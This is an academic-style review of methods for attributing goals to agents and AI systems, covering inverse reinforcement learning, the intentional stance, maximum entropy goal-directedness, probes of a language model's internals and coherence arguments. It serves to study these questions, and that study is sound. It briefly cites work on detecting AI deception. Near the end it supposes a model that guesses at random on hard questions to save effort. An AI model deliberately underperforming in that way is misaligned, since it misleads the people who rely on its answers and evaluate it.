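Economists often fix one reward in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, mentions giving an outside option a reward of 0 based on knowledge about the field. In a study of people who read serial fiction online, Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping to 0, which allowed them to separate the pleasure of the present chapter from the anticipation of later ones. This is reasonable if stopping is neutral, but less so if it leaves the reader anxious about a cliffhanger.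 Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly while the inferred rewards are wrong.

A wrong assumption about how an agent chooses its actions may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function when the agent does not follow the assumed rule, but that this function need not be the agent's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for experts whose behaviour is what a slightly different reward function would produce. In that case, the inferred reward carries over to other environments about as well as the expert does, apart from ordinary statistical error. The guarantee does not cover an expert with a systematic bias that no nearby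 reward function can reproduce.

Observers can also learn the model of behaviour from data, as in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). They need examples in which the reward is already known, such as people performing assigned tasks, and they must assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing their own aims.

There is no established psychology of AI systems to draw on. Developers can train a system on a reward function they wrote and record how it falls short, but those shortfalls are the system's errors only if it is actually pursuing that reward. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that there may be no fact about which goals they have.

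## Scoring how well a goal explains a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing goals to a system without first finding a goal inside it. In his view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps predict what it does. He called his method of prediction the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, work out what such an agent would do, and expect the system to do it. Taking the physical stance instead means predicting what the system will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

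In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A goal explains a game-playing computer much better than a mechanical description does. It takes only a few words to say that AlphaGo wants to win at Go, whereas a mechanical description of its policy network, the part that proposes moves, would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

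Knowing a system's goal may let us predict the outcome but not the steps that lead to it. A beginner who knows that AlphaGo is trying to win can be confident of losing and still have no idea where it will play next. To turn the intentional stance into a measurement, we therefore have to decide what we are using the goal to predict, and which other explanation its predictions must improve on.

### Agents and devices

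Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation using Bayes' rule. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the average probability that the device explanations gave to the actions the system actually took, and M_g the same for the agent explanations. An observer who starts with even odds should then conclude that

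P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The experiment tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the four balloons. A device's next move could depend on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules even without randomness.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, M_g was e^(−11.31) and M_d was e^(−18.16), so the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent. These odds were higher than for the triangle that took the shortest route because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the longer journey provided more evidence. The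 probability measures how confident an observer should be that the system is pursuing a goal, but it is a poor guide to how skilfully the system does so.

The result also depends on which explanations the observer allows. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed direction and went to the green one. The device explanation was far more probable if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation became far more probable once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The calculation classified it as a device because avoiding walls was not on the list of goals, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

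A longer list would not remove this dependence. Orseau and colleagues also consider every device that a computer program can describe, giving simpler programs more weight. A planner is itself a program, so anyone can turn an agent explanation into a device explanation by adding a general-purpose planner to the description of the goal. If the planner takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to 1, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs for slow computation counts against the device explanation, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation's planning is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complex goals. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and they call the definition "relative" in their subtitle.

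*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) adopts an earlier definition under which a system is an "as-if agent" only relative to a particular theory of rationality and particular settings for the agent's cognitive abilities.

### Would the behaviour change if its consequences did?

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, might mistake the rock for an agent. They propose testing instead whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, but a firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices.

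The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and the mouse has time to learn this. It will also start choosing left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way.

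Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects how often it gets cheese. If the mouse still adjusts, it cares about its position too. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

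The algorithm provably gives the right answer if every agent chooses its best option in every experiment and certain other conditions hold. That assumption avoids the problem of telling a mistake from an unusual preference. The experimenter must also be able to change how the world works and make the agent aware of the change, which is easier with a mouse in a box than with a firm.

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Similarly, most reinforcement learning systems would need retraining to cope with a change in what their actions do, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not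 the finished policy. AlphaGo's policy network, which does not learn during a game, would probably fail the test, though Orseau and colleagues use it as a clear example of a system that invites the intentional stance.

This matters when deciding whose objective to use to score a system. A thermostat alone has no objective, but a thermostat considered together with its designers may have the objective of a comfortable room, because they would have redesigned it to achieve that.

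### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a utility function U predicts the system's behaviour. The better the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is towards U.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

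The hypothesis that the mouse is optimising U has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so they assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. For a single choice, these policies are the ones given by the logistic rule, one for each level of competence β.

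The next step is to find which of these policies predicts the mouse best, using the logarithm of the probability as the score for each prediction. Finally, they subtract the score of somebody who guesses at random. With n possible actions, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

where π_β(a) is the probability that the policy with competence β gives to action a, and E averages over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions are added together.

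The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

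The calculation tries every β, so we don't need to know the mouse's competence in advance, and doubling every number in U doesn't change the result. An older method fixes β at 1, so doubling the utilities would change the prediction score for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more determined to get the cheese.

But β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. Any utility function and its negation get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This would separate the two mice, but only by assuming that a system usually does better than chance at achieving its goal.

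MEG does not measure ability either. Finding cheese in plain sight takes almost no intelligence, yet the perfect mouse gets the maximum score. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions, so comparing scores from tasks of different lengths can be misleading. For ten choices between two actions, it is about 6.9.

If U is unknown, the examiner chooses target variables, features of the world that the system's goal might depend on. The score is the highest that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, because the mouse could prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it gradually, along with β, until the predictions stop improving. The search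 can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

The best-fitting goal may be a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If a hospital robot affects patients' health only through the medicines it delivers, it scores at least as high for delivering medicines as for improving health. MEG therefore cannot show that health is the robot's final goal. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues could give better evidence, since one could tell the robot that the medicines had stopped working and see whether it still delivered them.

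### A narrower goal that fits better

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind blows it up an extra square with a probability of 0.3. It gets 10 points for being in a goal square, −10 for the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers made the goal region between one and four squares long and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then compared the actual reward function's score with the highest score their search found.

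| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward function | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With two or more goal squares, another utility function explained the policy much better than the one it was optimal for. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route more precisely. Fewer policies do well at the narrower goal, so success at it is stronger evidence of deliberate optimisation. (With one square, the search did not even match the actual reward function, which is possible because it gives only a lower bound.)

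We can misread people's goals in the same way. If a woman always posts her letters at the nearest of three post offices, the goal of reaching that particular one best predicts what she does. But if it closed, she would walk to another, which would show that the narrower goal was wrong. In CliffWorld, the agent's policy is optimal for both goals, so it performed equally well whichever one we choose.

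In another experiment, the agent made a fraction of its moves at random and otherwise followed its best policy. When 10% of its moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward function and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The gap between the two functions is probably due in part to the kind of mistake the agent makes. MEG assumes that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but an agent moving at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour.

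### What the examiner has to choose

MacDermott and colleagues describe several limits of their measure. The most important is that it depends heavily on the target variables. If these include the system's own actions and the set of utility functions is rich enough, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, for the same reason that a stone can count as perfectly efficient. They avoid this by choosing variables other than actions, such as the agent's position. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

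Leaving out a variable relevant to the goal can make the score too low. If a mouse is looking for water and the examiner records only cheese, the mouse may score close to 0. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal. The level of detail also matters because recording whether the mouse got any cheese may give a different score from recording how many grams it got.

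Scores can also change with the conditions. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A goal may also predict behaviour well in familiar situations only because it usually coincides with the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests under changed conditions, like those of Kenton and colleagues, might distinguish such a goal from the real one.

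"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also criticises the earlier test, which two of its authors helped to devise. That test's algorithm needs somebody to label certain variables as describing how the world works, and the same causal model may contain an agent with these labels and none without them. MEG doesn't need the labels, but it requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

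### Is there an objective fact about goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main argument is that adding a condition to a goal produces a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or secure it for later, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

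They also object that MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and one might move away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions and require assumptions about what each mouse knows about the other.

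Some of their counterexamples are less damaging. In one, the mouse falls into the same black hole whether it goes left or right, so random movement is as good as any strategy for reaching it. MEG gives every such mouse a score of 0 for reaching the black hole if the utility function depends only on where the mouse ends up. This seems right, because the mouse's movements are no evidence of what it wants.

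How well a formal model fits a system is an objective fact, even if, as Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, that is all the scores reveal. Anyone who chooses the same target variables, set of utility functions and situations will get the same score of 0.19 for the mouse, and would get a lower one if the mouse began to ignore the cheese. The score depends on these choices but is still objective, just as speed is objective even though it depends on what we measure it against.

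This reply refutes the claim that goal attributions are merely matters of interpretation, but it doesn't establish that each system has one true goal. Different variables lead to different best-fitting goals, and even with the variables fixed, several goals may fit equally well. We can settle some of the questions about cheese by offering the mouse a different piece or delaying its meal, but after each experiment somebody could propose a finer distinction. How far to continue depends on what the observer needs to know, and someone who wants to bait a trap with cheddar needs to know only that the mouse will come for cheddar.

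Preferring cheese and preferring to avoid it get the same MEG in every environment, so more experiments cannot break the tie. A good fit therefore does not give the mouse a determinate objective, meaning one that the facts fix uniquely apart from harmless changes of scale.

Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as practical tools, provided that users state the assumptions and apply them only where they are suitable. They suggest putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first attributing goals to any of them. They acknowledge that a simulation that is realistic now may not remain so, because the way people use AI systems will keep changing.

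### Looking inside a language model

If several goals fit a system's behaviour, its internal workings might help to decide between them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received a text version of the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

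The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves in mazes were optimal. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model always succeeded when it had to collect a key to open a door on the way. One would expect these results from a system that is trying to reach the goal square and finds some routes harder than others.

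The keys also affected the model's behaviour when they were useless. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" therefore does not fully describe what the model tends to do, whether its tendency to pick up keys counts as a second goal or a habit.

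The researchers trained probes to study the agent's internal states. Probes are small programs that learn to read information from the activity of a neural network. Each probe had to identify what was in each square of the grid: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The better kind of probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It located the agent and the goal approximately, on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

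These decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Among moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. An agent with a wrong map may move away from its goal while trying to reach it. Examining a model's internals could therefore help separate a mistaken belief from a different goal, which behavioural scores tend not to distinguish.

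That percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices agreed less well with the single most likely decoded map than with the real grid. Agreement with the decoded map improved when Arghal and colleagues considered up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes agreement easier.

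It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer at the points used for the probes had no effect.

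Other probes were used to predict the model's future actions from its internal activity. The best of these probes predicted the next action correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, the probe predicted sequences of five actions correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The internal activity therefore contains some information about actions several steps ahead, which is evidence of planning that predicting the next action alone could not provide.

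None of this identifies a goal that the experimenters didn't already know. They told the model in the prompt to reach the goal square, and they trained the probe to find the square with that label. A model that had to avoid the square would also need to keep track of the square's location. To discover an unknown goal, a probe would have to detect what a system wants as well as what it represents, and it would need examples of systems whose goals were already known.

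Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such examples would carry over from one system to another, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but the experiment shows only that these probes couldn't extract the information. The weights determine what a network does, so running it on examples of each task could reveal which one it had learned, and better probes might still succeed.

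A goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese even though nothing in its brain represents cheese. In mice, El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked progress through a task and was not specific to any one goal. If AI systems work in a similar way, a search for an internal description of the goal might find nothing, even in a system that reaches the goal every time.

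Without restrictions, internal evidence can fit too many interpretations, just as behaviour can. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo define when a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a hidden world that it is trying to influence. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters.) Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way if its internal changes count as actions, although they affect nothing outside it. Internal evidence narrows the candidates most when researchers can test an interpretation by changing the internal states and predicting what the system will do next.

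## Whether more capable systems have clearer objectives

It may be hard to work out what a mouse or a language model is pursuing because it doesn't pursue anything very definite. Some researchers expect more capable systems to have clearer objectives, because an agent with conflicting preferences wastes resources, and a highly capable agent would notice the waste and stop it. If they are right, a superintelligence would act as if it were maximising a single utility function, and an examiner could at least score it on its own objective.

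### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and it accepts. It then pays 1 unit to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again but only 97 units, and after ten such rounds it will have 70.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of what philosophers call a money pump, in which somebody prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis.

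People can have sensible reasons for preferences like these. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a newly appointed professor who pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The dean also has a third contract. Suppose it offers a middle rank at $5,500. A professor who chooses by rank when salaries differ by $500 or less, and by salary otherwise, will prefer the full professorship to the middle post, the middle post to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean can therefore keep collecting bribes for swaps until the professor runs out of money.

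A strategy is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. Trading round the cycle is dominated by refusing to trade, which leaves the agent with A and all its money. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the main statement of the argument built on such cases, argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. People could not expect to catch a superintelligence making such exploitable mistakes, because it could see any mistake that they could.

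An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a reason to remove the cycle, because the cycle can lead it to waste resources. It can do so by dropping any one of the three preferences. If it drops C over A, its ranking becomes A, B, C. If it drops A over B, the ranking is B, C, A, and if it drops B over C, the ranking is C, A, B. All three stop the losses equally well. So even if capable agents end up with clear objectives, there may be no fact beforehand about which objective a particular agent will have.

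### Does consistency imply a goal?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, because a utility function over whole histories, including the agent's own actions, can be made to fit any policy. This is the construction that made a stone in a field perfectly efficient. It also fits the agent that trades in circles. If that agent values going round the cycle more than 3 units of money, it has lost nothing it cares about.

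Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches. Nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences for a trader to use against it. It might even be intelligent, in the sense that it contains an accurate model of the world and of how to change it, even if that model never affects its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then our reason for expecting an AI system to have goals comes from what people choose to build, not from consistency.

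The money pump argument also depends on assuming that the agent cares only about the state of the world, not how it got that way. If the agent cares only about its final holdings, no utility function that values money can explain why it paid 3 units to end up with A again. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be of this kind. The assumption would also exclude some familiar concerns, such as keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present.

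In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's reasoning but thinks it misses a connection. He replies that if it is a good idea to model a system as maximising expected utility, then its behaviour will seem goal-directed. We can describe the twitching robot as a maximiser, but we would have to list its twitches to say what it maximises, so the description gains us nothing. Measures of goal-directedness use a similar standard.

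Another reply is that reinforcement learning usually rewards results, and a system that goes in circles gets fewer of them. A program that keeps undoing and redoing the same change to a piece of code will pass fewer tests in the time available than one that makes the change once. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to be consistent about whatever their training rewarded. It supplies the assumption that Shah said was missing, though it is a fact about training rather than a theorem. It also applies only to what was rewarded. A system trained to write code may have no consistent ranking of paintings, because none of its rewards depended on one.

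Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a more modest conclusion, that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee that an agent will have goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise grants that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour, and separately considers whether agents are likely to become more coherent, other things being equal. Grace's conclusion seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes to some extent, since its inconsistencies leave it with less of what it wants, but the twitching robot is under no such pressure.

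### Preferences with gaps

Defenders of the argument usually appeal to "coherence theorems", which they take to prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that people cite, finds that none of them proves this, and denies that any such theorem exists.

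Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with four conditions on preferences and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve certain losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than her preferences. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she would spend £1.20 to get back £1. She has to correct her probabilities, but nothing follows about whether she should want rain. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

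Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that an agent always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Completeness rules out a third attitude, which he calls a preferential gap. To tell a gap from indifference, we can make one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot will make you prefer it. But suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you without a preference, in which case you have a preferential gap between the two.

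Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe such gaps as found throughout ordinary life and argue that decision theory should allow for them. The manager choosing between the two hospital scheduling systems may have one. System A's lead over system B was 20 − 2c, where c is the number of treated patients that one serious error cancels out. If the manager thinks any c from 4 to 20 is reasonable, A is ahead on some reasonable values and behind on others, and this would still be true if A treated one more patient a day.

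A money pump can also exploit gaps in preferences. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for both. You have no preference either way, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg alone for the album. Again you have no preference, so you might accept, and you end up a dollar poorer than if you had refused both trades.

Thornley replies that your preferences don't force you to make both trades. You can follow a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. You gave up the egg and the dollar, so you would keep the album when he offers you the egg alone. The policy prevents every money pump of this type. It also never makes you act against your preferences, if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can work out in advance what you would do at each stage. If you don't know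 which trades are coming, a loss may be due to your ignorance rather than a defect in your preferences.

Some defenders of the original argument answer that an agent with gaps would have a reason to close them. Suppose the hospital manager considers two changes. One would treat 20 more patients a day and cause two more errors, which is an improvement if c is below 10. The other would treat 15 fewer patients and cause three fewer errors, which is an improvement if c is above 5. If she rejects every change that would be worse under some reasonable value of c, she will reject both. Yet together they would treat 5 more patients and cause one fewer error, which is better whatever c is. If she had settled on a c of 8, she would have accepted both. She does lose an improvement by leaving c unsettled, but only because she judges each change by itself. If she considered the two together, she could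 accept them without deciding how much an error matters.

An agent can therefore become more capable and still have gaps in its preferences. These gaps also weaken the case for the other conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume that preferences are complete. An examiner can't determine a single utility function for an agent with gaps, because it doesn't have one. In the manager's case, every c from 4 to 20 gives a utility function consistent with the manager's preferences, and none of them is the true one.

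If an agent values some resource and can foresee the trades it will face, high capability gives us reason to expect that it won't keep handing over that resource for nothing. An examiner who knows which resource the agent values can use this to rule out some accounts of how it ranks everything else. But the examiner can't use it to discover what the agent values in the first place, because a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both avoid such losses.

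### A survey of judged coherence

These arguments are about ideal agents. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to find out whether more intelligent things in the real world are also more coherent, which he doubted. He recruited a small group of scientists he knew, who had all researched neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked these by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he explained in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function could account for their behaviour.

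The raters who judged coherence tended to rate more intelligent entities as less coherent. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. Sohl-Dickstein called this idea the hot mess theory of intelligence, because very intelligent creatures such as people often pursue shifting and incompatible aims.

Sohl-Dickstein presented his survey as a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it does more things that puzzle us.

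Even if coherence does fall as capability rises, a less coherent agent may be better at achieving its objectives. Sohl-Dickstein treated an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40.

### Systematic and random errors

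Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its answers average 10, so all its error is variance. If a third model alternates between 11 and 13, its bias² is 4 and its variance is 1. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.2 for the third. (For multiple-choice questions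 they used a version of this calculation for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.)

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. Each question generally received at least 30 answers.

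The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This could be because hard questions take longer and produce more guessing. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still substantially more incoherent.

Model size had a less regular effect. On the easiest MMLU questions, random error made up a smaller share of total error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest, the share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors throughout.

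Suppose a small model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 5 and 10. Error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67, even though the variance halves. "More incoherent" here means that a larger share of the remaining error is random, not that the model's behaviour as a whole is more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This let them test whether a model first learns the right objective or how to pursue it reliably. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

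Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and bias did not change. If a model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging four attempts lowers the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent usually can't average over actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

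Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements only partly support this, because bias and variance don't reliably indicate whether a model has a goal. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia shows pure bias, but the cause is a false belief. Random behavior can also serve a goal, as when good players of rock, paper, scissors vary their choices on purpose. Similarly, a model with the goal of saving effort might guess at random whenever a question looks hard, and its errors would be nearly all variance.

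Bias also exists only relative to a target, so someone must supply an objective before calculating it. Hägele and colleagues therefore relied on tasks with known answers. When they made the safety questions open-ended, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from correct. They accept that systematic error could come to dominate if developers specify the wrong training objective, because a more capable model would pursue that objective more accurately. They believe this was not a significant problem in their own tasks.

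### Fitting utility functions to language models

A study from the Center for AI Safety seems to point the other way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

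They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predict the rest.

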